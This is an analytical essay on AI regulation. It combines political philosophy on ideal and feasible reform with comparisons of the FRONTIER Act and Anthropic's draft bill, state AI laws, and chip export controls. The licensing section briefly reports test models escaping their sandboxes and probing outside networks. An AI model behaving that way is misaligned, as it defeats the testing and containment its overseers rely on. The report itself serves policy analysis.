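The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends Rawls, accepts that a climber can compare two peaks without knowing which peak is highest. But he says the comparison is conclusive only if both peaks lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A climber who only ever walks uphill can get stuck on a foothill, because she may have to go down before she can go higher. Simmons concludes that people need the ideal as a target, even if they don't need it to compare options.

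Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, explains that for Simmons, policies must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and should reduce the worst injustices first. Simmons judges possibility and effectiveness across a whole strategy for ending injustice, so a policy that does less good in the short term can rank above one that would close off later progress.

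Valentini thinks Simmons is probably right that the ideal should have some influence on which path people take, though she says philosophers have hardly explored how. She adds that some paths are ruled out for moral reasons. A civil war that killed many people would not be justified merely because it was the quickest way to a just society.

Simmons gives a good reason to look ahead, but it is less clear that people must look all the way to the summit. A climber could compare several complete routes, each with its own end point, and choose the best of them without knowing whether a higher mountain exists elsewhere. Sen's point about pairs of peaks also applies to pairs of routes. Simmons also seems to understate the importance of the lower peaks, since people may have to live on them for generations.

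### Gaus's choice

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus doubts that anyone can know the best arrangement well enough to guide reform by it. He argues that institutions interact, so many different arrangements are each better than any close variation on them, and that people can judge only arrangements similar to their own with any confidence.

Page (2018), in the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal*, illustrates the first point with a society that runs each of ten areas of life by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible arrangements. In his example, the ideal scores 100 for justice, an arrangement that differs from it in two areas scores 80, and one that differs in eight scores 90.

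Page also describes how such a landscape could arise at a university. Suppose that in the ideal arrangement professors vote on who teaches which class, the market sets salaries and fixed rules assign students to classes. At present an office assigns the teachers, and students bid for places in classes using a special currency. The office learns from the bids which teachers students want. Letting the professors vote would bring the university one step closer to its ideal, but they might form blocs and trade votes, and no office would use the information in the bids.

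If every step towards the ideal were an improvement, the landscape would have a single peak, and reformers could reach it through successive improvements. If it had many peaks but people had a complete map, they would only have to accept a temporary loss on the way to the highest. When the landscape is rugged and the map is poor, people face what Gaus calls "The Choice" between a fairly certain improvement close at hand, which may be large, and the pursuit of "a considerably less certain ideal". Ryan Muldoon, who introduces the symposium, explains the book's title by the danger that people committed to an ideal, perhaps a mistaken one, will make their society less just while pursuing it.

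Suppose a society scores 50 and a familiar reform would raise it to 60. Pursuing an ideal worth 100 means dismantling institutions that work tolerably well, and if the attempt fails, the society will end up at 40. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three, because 100/3 + 40 × 2/3 = 60. People know much more about the familiar reform, and if Gaus is right, they will seldom have good evidence about whether the ideal's chance of success is that high.

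People may also change their idea of the best arrangement as they move towards it and learn more about themselves and their institutions. The philosopher Karl Popper worried that the steps already taken might then lead away from the new aim, and that correcting course would expose people to the same risk again. Defenders of ideal theory answer that an ideal can be incomplete and provisional, a best guess that people revise with experience. This makes ideals easier to construct, but it also weakens the case for making sacrifices for them, because people may change their aim before they reach it.

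She has more reason to choose routes that she can learn from and leave. In politics, this is a reason to try reforms in a few places first and to pass laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Gaus favours an open society in which communities pursue different ideals but share a public morality that lets them hold one another to account.

### When the better step starts the worse path

Suppose the party leaders offer the senator a deal. They will pass one small AI bill of her choice this year, but they will not allow a vote on the strong bill until the next Congress. She can choose the weak bill, which makes companies publish their safety plans, or a bill that creates a small government office to test AI systems. The weak bill is worth 10 and the testing office 4. The strong bill would add 40 to either.

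If the weak bill passes, the companies will say that Congress has dealt with the problem, and her staff think the strong bill's chance in the next Congress will be only 5 per cent. If the testing office exists, the government will have people who can run the tests and evidence of why they matter. The staff put the strong bill's chance at 30 per cent in that case. Adding the value of each first step to the expected value of the second gives

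Weak bill first: 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 12

Testing office first: 4 + 0.30 × 40 = 16

The weak bill is better by 10 to 4 if the senator compares single steps, but the testing office is better by 16 to 12 if she compares whole paths. Even dominance gives the wrong answer if she applies it only to this year's bills. Both are certain to pass and the weak bill does more good, so it dominates, and she would drop the testing office even though it starts the better path.

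She could see this without knowing what the perfect AI law would be. The strong bill may be far from perfect, but it is a better law, and one first step makes it more likely than the other does. Thinking about ideals can still help her find such options, because she can't compare a path that nobody has imagined.

The result depends on a forecast about the next Congress. The testing office does 6 less good now than the weak bill, and the strong bill is worth 40, so the office is the better choice only if it raises the strong bill's chance of passing by more than 15 percentage points over what the weak bill would. Her staff estimate a difference of 25 points. But if there is an even chance that the next election will change Congress so much that her choice won't affect the strong bill's prospects, the expected difference falls to 12.5 points, and she should choose the weak bill. This is Gaus's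 worry on a small scale. The benefit of the first step is fairly clear, but the expected benefit of the second shrinks as the forecast becomes less reliable.

The forecast could also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Hendrix argues that anyone planning a route to a more just society needs a theory of what stands in the way, and he contrasts three, which he associates with John Stuart Mill, Marx and Michel Foucault. The main obstacle is unexamined inherited ideas in the first, the organisation of the economy in the second, and institutions and accepted knowledge that support each other in the third.

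If Mill's view fits AI policy best, published safety plans might help the strong bill pass by showing the public how little the companies do. If they raised its chance to 20 per cent, passing the weak bill first would be worth 10 + 0.20 × 40 = 18, and the weak bill would be better both on its own and when later reforms are counted. If the main obstacle is the companies' economic power, the staff's pessimism looks more plausible.

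Hendrix also thinks that power can distort theorists' own ideas about a just society. He therefore suggests that ideal theory may be logically prior without having to be done first, so people would start with the injustices they already know how to reduce. For the senator, this favours the weak bill unless she has good evidence about how the two first steps would affect the strong bill.

In this example, the strong bill's feasibility is zero this year, because there will be no vote, but 30 per cent for a plan that starts with the testing office and ends in the next Congress. On Lawford-Smith's account, the agent's best action can be a sequence of steps. A feasibility score is therefore incomplete without a deadline.

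### Duties to make an option more feasible

Gilabert reaches a similar conclusion about Celeste, a party leader in one of his examples. She can form an alliance with a less progressive party and win the next election. The alliance would achieve some social justice, but the other party would dominate it, and deeper reforms would become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she refuses, she can build up her own party and win the election after that at the head of an alliance that would go much further. Gilabert thinks she has reason to look beyond the option that is better in the short term.

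He argues that people can have what he calls dynamic duties. An ordinary duty requires someone to achieve a result in present circumstances, whereas a dynamic duty requires her to change the circumstances so that a result becomes achievable, or more achievable. His example is workers who first campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces. On this view, the senator cannot dismiss the strong bill just because its chance is low today. If she can raise that chance without giving up too much, she may have a duty to do so.

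Gilabert recommends comparing the expected value of whole paths, including the path of leaving things alone, and he lists several ways an attractive path can go wrong. The first step may violate people's rights for the sake of later benefits, which is sometimes unacceptable however large the benefits are. The first step may also become permanent, as the testing office would if Congress decided that testing without the power to block a release was enough. Finally, it may risk a catastrophe. If starting with the testing office carried an extra 5 per cent risk of an outcome worth −100, the expected value of that path would fall by 5 points, from 16 to 11, below the 12 for starting with the weak bill.

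When people can't assign probabilities at all, he suggests that they might choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad if the stakes are extremely high, and the path with the best possible outcome if little is at stake. He does not think uncertainty justifies ignoring the future, since the status quo has an uncertain future too. Ignorance is a soft constraint, and people may have a duty to reduce it through research.

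Critics may object that Gilabert's approach encourages people to pursue ideal projects that are likely to fail, then give up on politics and miss modest reforms they could easily have won. Gilabert answers that it does not recommend such projects, because it takes the probability of success into account. This is a sound defence of the theory, but in practice the idea of a dynamic duty gives any failing campaign an excuse, since its leaders can always say that this year's defeat prepared the ground for a later victory. Nobody can refute this unless the leaders say how much more likely the victory has become, and by when.

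The senator can avoid this by writing down her forecast before she chooses. She would give up 6 points of good this year because she expects the testing office to raise the strong bill's chance to 30 per cent by the next Congress. If her staff still put the chance at 12 per cent after the office has run for two years, starting with the office is worth 4 + 0.12 × 40 = 8.8 points, less than the 12 she expected from the weak bill. She should then be much more sceptical of any proposal to spend another two years preparing for the strong bill.

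## Licensing AI developers

The senator's two bills belong to a wider range of rules, from voluntary promises by companies to a licence they must get before building anything. To compare these rules, suppose a company trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the company's own tests miss this.

A company that makes a voluntary commitment promises to test its models but faces no penalty if it stops. Such a promise prevents harm only if the company would be careful anyway, or if its staff and customers hold it to the promise. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that federal AI policy under President Trump has relied mainly on such pledges and on executive orders.

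Compulsory disclosure requires a company to publish its safety plan and report serious incidents. An outside scientist might notice that the plan includes no test of whether the company's AI would help someone make a virus. But the company doesn't have to add one, so disclosure works mostly through bad publicity.

Compulsory outside evaluation can be a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows its own plan, so it would miss the virus problem if the plan never mentions viruses. An adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough, so it could find the problem. After either kind of evaluation, the company may still be free to release the model.

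A government with the power to block a model after release can stop it once someone has found a danger. This works while the model runs on the company's computers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, other people may have copies that the government cannot block.

A licence required before release would keep a model from the public until a regulator or an approved tester had cleared it. But models can also cause harm during development. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* mentions test models that escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them, and probed outside networks. A licence required before training could cover such cases, but the regulator could judge only the company's precautions because there would be no model to test yet.

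### Two bills in autumn 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shared with congressional offices. The main safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

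Neither bill would require AI developers to get a licence in the strict sense. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because large developers would have to file a yearly ownership statement and pay a fee to build or run such a model. But the bill gives the government no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, so this is registration rather than licensing. The bill does require licences for evaluators.

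The table compares the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with press accounts of the Anthropic draft.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence, which the Commerce Department can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer, which may not tie payment to the result |
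| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Minimum harm at risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage | The same |
| Sources of danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
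| State laws | No new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | Overrides state rules in the same three areas |

To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. This threat matters because the bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is an expected-value trade-off, so an evaluator who expected enormous benefits could approve a model with a considerable risk of disaster.

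The Anthropic draft may cover more companies than the FRONTIER Act. The Act requires adequacy assessments only of developers with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years, while somewhat smaller ones need only compliance audits. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind the draft, which covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue is above 500 million dollars or their annual AI research budget is above 1 billion.

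The proposals differ most on the power to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. The company could demand a hearing within the department, but except for constitutional claims, it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. Under the Anthropic draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model.

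The bills treated state laws similarly at first but have since diverged. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the statutes that the FRONTIER Act's override targets. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, but the July text has no end date. On November 19, Trahan announced a revised bill that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would set a federal floor and let more protective state laws stand. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month.

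### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates criticized the Anthropic draft within days, and the blogger thezvi collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The mildest critic was Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. He called the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the power to halt models and on the government's authority to write detailed rules. He thought it was better in some places, such as evaluators' access to information. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the draft would leave people less protected than they are now. He read it as stopping states from suspending dangerous models while setting a very high bar for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic's own framework says Congress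 should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

Some criticism of the Anthropic draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people, and that only the Commerce Department could intervene. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds and would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so these objections give no reason to prefer it to the Anthropic draft.

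Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reprints with rebuttals in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had taken the harm threshold from California law but that it was probably time to revisit it. He promised clearer wording on the states' role and said that Anthropic was working on ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended a meaningful court test for halting models as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also defended the override on grounds of feasibility, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit other regulation.

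Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The company also gains commercially from a law that makes its products hard to stop. Its motives don't determine which bill is better, because the same worry would apply if a neutral party raised it.

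A rough calculation suggests that the disagreement about courts depends on how much harm a dangerous model could cause and how often the Secretary's orders would concern real dangers. Suppose a judge takes five days to rule and always rules correctly, while the Secretary acts at once but is sometimes wrong. A truly dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance each day of causing 10 billion dollars of harm, so five days' delay costs 1 billion on average. A mistaken suspension lasts 45 days and costs 20 million a day, or 0.9 billion. The Secretary's power is then better if more than 47 per cent of the orders concern real dangers. If the harm would be 100 billion, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. People who expect catastrophes on that scale will therefore want the Secretary to have this power even if they distrust the officials using it, unless they think those officials would use it almost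 entirely to punish companies.

### What legislatures have passed

Several jurisdictions have passed disclosure laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York has a similar law, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

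Stronger proposals have mostly stalled. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, but Congress has not enacted the idea. California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing for many of the most advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would also have needed a way to turn the models off, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). After the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, softened it, Anthropic cautiously supported it (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener returned a year later with SB 53, which dropped the testing requirement, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California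 AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

A mild bill can also fail. Utah's HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent. It died after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Laws that pass may not last either. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes important testing requirements.

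US states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12 per cent, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national standard. This base rate covers bills on every AI subject, including bills that nobody pushed hard, so it probably understates the chance that a safety bill with a determined sponsor becomes law.

The federal government's stated position is against strong regulation but not against every rule. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Reuters reported in early November that President Trump did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A disclosure law with modest enforcement might fit both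 remarks, but requiring a licence to train models would be very hard to reconcile with either.

Trump's view matters because he can veto a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

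The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

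### The case against licensing

One objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition, because the cost of complying is roughly fixed. Paying 20 million dollars a year for evaluators and lawyers would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns 50 million. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made a similar complaint about the Anthropic draft, warning that it could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

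The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* stresses that the bill ties its main duties to very large investments in AI. But the bill lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If better methods allowed a company to train a model as dangerous as those the law covers with half the computing power, the model might fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

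Critics also doubt that regulators know enough to judge AI models. Blocking a harmless model or approving a dangerous one would be a serious mistake, and technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date. For this reason, King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports licensing the evaluators and leaving the technical standards to them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of private governance, wants licensed evaluators to compete and improve their methods while the government removes those whose work fails. Fathom also thinks the government should be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

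A government that relies on private evaluators still needs its own expertise to judge them. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, questions whether the regulator would have the capacity to do this. The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing evaluators.

Without licences, competition among evaluators could make matters worse. Bullock expects them to win customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Suppose ten evaluators each have an independent 80 per cent chance of catching a particular flaw. The chance that at least one would miss it is 89 per cent, and a company that could identify such an evaluator would have a reason to hire it. With only three licensed evaluators, each with a 95 per cent chance of catching the flaw, the chance that at least one would miss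 it is 14 per cent. This is a good argument for licensing evaluators, although three firms may not be enough to assess every developer on time.

Fully private governance would rely entirely on voluntary standards. The US experts RAND surveyed in early 2025 considered such standards more promising than mandatory ones, but their judgment combined desirability with feasibility. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Mother Jones, doubts that companies will address the risks unless the government changes their incentives. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois also weaken the claim that only voluntary standards are feasible.

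### Ranking the two bills

The FRONTIER Act could dominate the Anthropic draft. Someone who agrees with Bullock that the Act is the stronger bill may also think it more likely to pass the new Congress, because it has sponsors from both parties and Democrats have resisted overriding state laws. The Act would then be both more desirable and more feasible. But the president might be more willing to sign the Anthropic draft, which overrides state laws more firmly and makes it harder to halt a model. If that makes the draft more likely to become law, neither bill dominates the other.

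Trading off desirability against feasibility requires comparing each bill with the state laws it would replace. Suppose those laws do 5 units of good, and that in their place the FRONTIER Act would do 12 and the Anthropic draft 9. The Act would then improve on existing law by 7 units and the draft by 4. If the Act has a 20 per cent chance of becoming law, the draft needs a 35 per cent chance to be equally worth pursuing, since 0.20 × 7 = 0.35 × 4 = 1.4. Ignoring the state laws would give 27 per cent, because the draft would do three-quarters as much good as the Act.

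If Calvin is right, the draft would do less good than the state laws, say 4 units instead of 5. Its improvement is then −1, so a higher chance of passage makes the draft a worse proposal. Doing nothing would dominate it, because doing nothing is certain to succeed and leaves people better protected.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can test each concession in the same way, without accepting or rejecting the whole Anthropic draft. If dropping the licences for evaluators lowered the bill's improvement from 7 to 6 and raised its chance of passing from 20 to 24 per cent, the expected improvement would rise slightly, from 1.4 to 1.44. If requiring a judge's approval before halting a model lowered the improvement to 5 and raised the chance to 25 per cent, the expected improvement would fall to 1.25. That concession would be a mistake even though it would make the bill more likely to pass.

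Estimates of how many votes a concession would win may be unreliable. The changes to SB 1047 won over Anthropic but not the governor, whose signature the bill needed. Trahan's switch to a federal floor might make the FRONTIER Act more valuable and more likely to pass a Democratic House, but it could lose Republican votes and the president's support. A concession can also affect later bills, since a weak federal law may reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

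Lexical priority gives more extreme answers. With desirability first, a person who thinks a licence before training would prevent the most harm should pursue it ahead of both bills, however hostile the president is, and someone who would rather ban superintelligence should pursue a ban. With feasibility first, voluntary commitments rank highest because companies have already made them. A threshold rule is more useful here because desirability has a natural minimum. A federal law should protect people at least as well as the state laws it overrides. Anthropic's June framework sets a similar condition. The FRONTIER Act with a federal floor should meet this minimum, because stronger state laws would stay in force. The Anthropic draft meets it only if Calvin and Bores are wrong about the text, or if Anthropic's promised revisions change the text enough.

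Preferring the FRONTIER Act requires believing that the Commerce Secretary would mostly use the emergency power against real dangers, that companies would otherwise choose lenient evaluators, and that the bill is not much less likely to become law than the Anthropic draft. A person could prefer the Anthropic draft because they expect a president to use an emergency power against disfavoured companies and think a judge could act fast enough in a real emergency. They could also think the FRONTIER Act is better but prefer the draft because its higher chance of becoming law makes up for the difference. In both cases, they would also have to believe that the draft improves on existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

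## Compute controls

A government that wants to license AI developers first has to find them, and their computing power is the easiest thing to look for. Anyone can copy a trained model or read about an algorithm, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute suits regulation because governments can detect it, restrict access to it and measure its use. Few companies can make the chips. As of 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced ones, and its only rivals were Samsung and Intel.

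Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a model on 10,000 advanced chips from the American designer Nvidia. An export control would require the seller to get a licence from the US government before shipping them to China. If the company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, no chips enter China, so the government needs a separate rule on remote access. A reporting duty would let the company train but require it to tell a regulator once the run passed a set number of operations. Controls might also be built into the chips, so that they count their operations, reveal their location or stop working without a valid permit.

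### The rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

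On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security brought a rule covering this route into force. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes its main condition in a client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way, and classifies customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

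The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them at full speed would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They would take more than four years to reach the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so both would take longer. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not enough at one site to train a model that competes with the largest.

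The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already owns. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company, which then asks for 200 more. The operator would exceed the limit and need a licence, even though no chips would be shipped. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't share that information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

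The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The remote-access limit does not apply to shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau has since confirmed that the deadline is February 17, 2027, and will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

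The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing time fell outside its regulations, because the seller sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. The bureau also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers. The new rule nevertheless treats large-scale renting of computing power to Chinese companies as having been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government.

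### The effect on Chinese developers

The best evidence so far comes from unnamed people in the industry. Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents most of its training capacity abroad, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, and its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has tried to rent more in Europe, but the rule's limit applies there too.

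Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a new flagship model. The rule can't explain that delay, since it took effect only on November 19. One source partly blamed stronger American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, but thought the rule could push the release into 2027. Crediting the whole slowdown to chip controls would therefore overestimate their effect.

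VOA quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the gap between Chinese and leading US models to widen in the near term. Chan also thinks the pressure could make China's industry less vulnerable later, because developers will move to Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Other observers quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* agree that the short-term pressure could speed up the switch. They also report little effect on companies that build applications, because few of them train their own models.

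If Chan is right, the effect of controls could reverse over time. A control might set Chinese developers back a year now but also give China a chip industry that American controls cannot reach. Ansari describes a similar result from a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival to innovate, while very lax ones let evasion continue. The study models incentives, so we can't use it to judge how close the present rule is to either extreme.

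### Smuggling and enforcement

Renting was at least arguably legal before November. Smuggling is a separate problem, and public evidence on it is poor. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The case became a political scandal after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered the former executive a Chinese asset, but AFP could not verify that claim. Lau and colleagues report that the case led both parties to criticise how the Trump administration had policed chip sales.

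One prominent case is weak evidence of how much diversion there is in total. Ansari cites an assessment by Belfield that the controls have been mostly successful and that diversion has been fairly small, although re-export through third countries does happen. Trade figures alone can't show how much diversion occurs, because a chip that enters Malaysia may stay there legally, serve a Chinese customer remotely or be re-exported. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them should use about 7 megawatts when busy. If a site that imported 10,000 never uses more than 3 megawatts, many of the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

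Congress may soon add to the controls. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns chip sales to China, the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would have chips tagged so that officials can tell which country they are in. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

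*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the OVERWATCH Act as introduced in the House. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so this power would matter most when two-thirds of each chamber opposed a sale. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly and so remove much of the doubt about the November rule.

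Feasibility can change quickly. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The three new measures have survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Nvidia's influence was a soft constraint, and a month of scandal seems to have weakened it more than years of policy argument did.

### What chips can and cannot do

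Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing compute, including some that work outside the chip, such as inspections. It rates each by how close it is to working. The table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use or ready to use | Cloud companies' billing records; software that recognises AI training; power metering; inspections; export controls |
| Prototype stage, needing engineering but no new research | Registry of chips; software that checks a chip's location; identity checks that work across cloud companies |
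| Design without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters in chips; logs that prove how someone trained a model; off-switches |
| Concept only | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it; limits on the links between chips |

Even the mechanisms at the top of the table have weaknesses. In tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose it is equally accurate at recognising other work, and one job in a hundred on a cloud service is AI training. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16 per cent of the flagged jobs would be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how it performs when customers try to hide their training.

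Checking a chip's location is the most promising of the prototypes. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, think several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could run the check.

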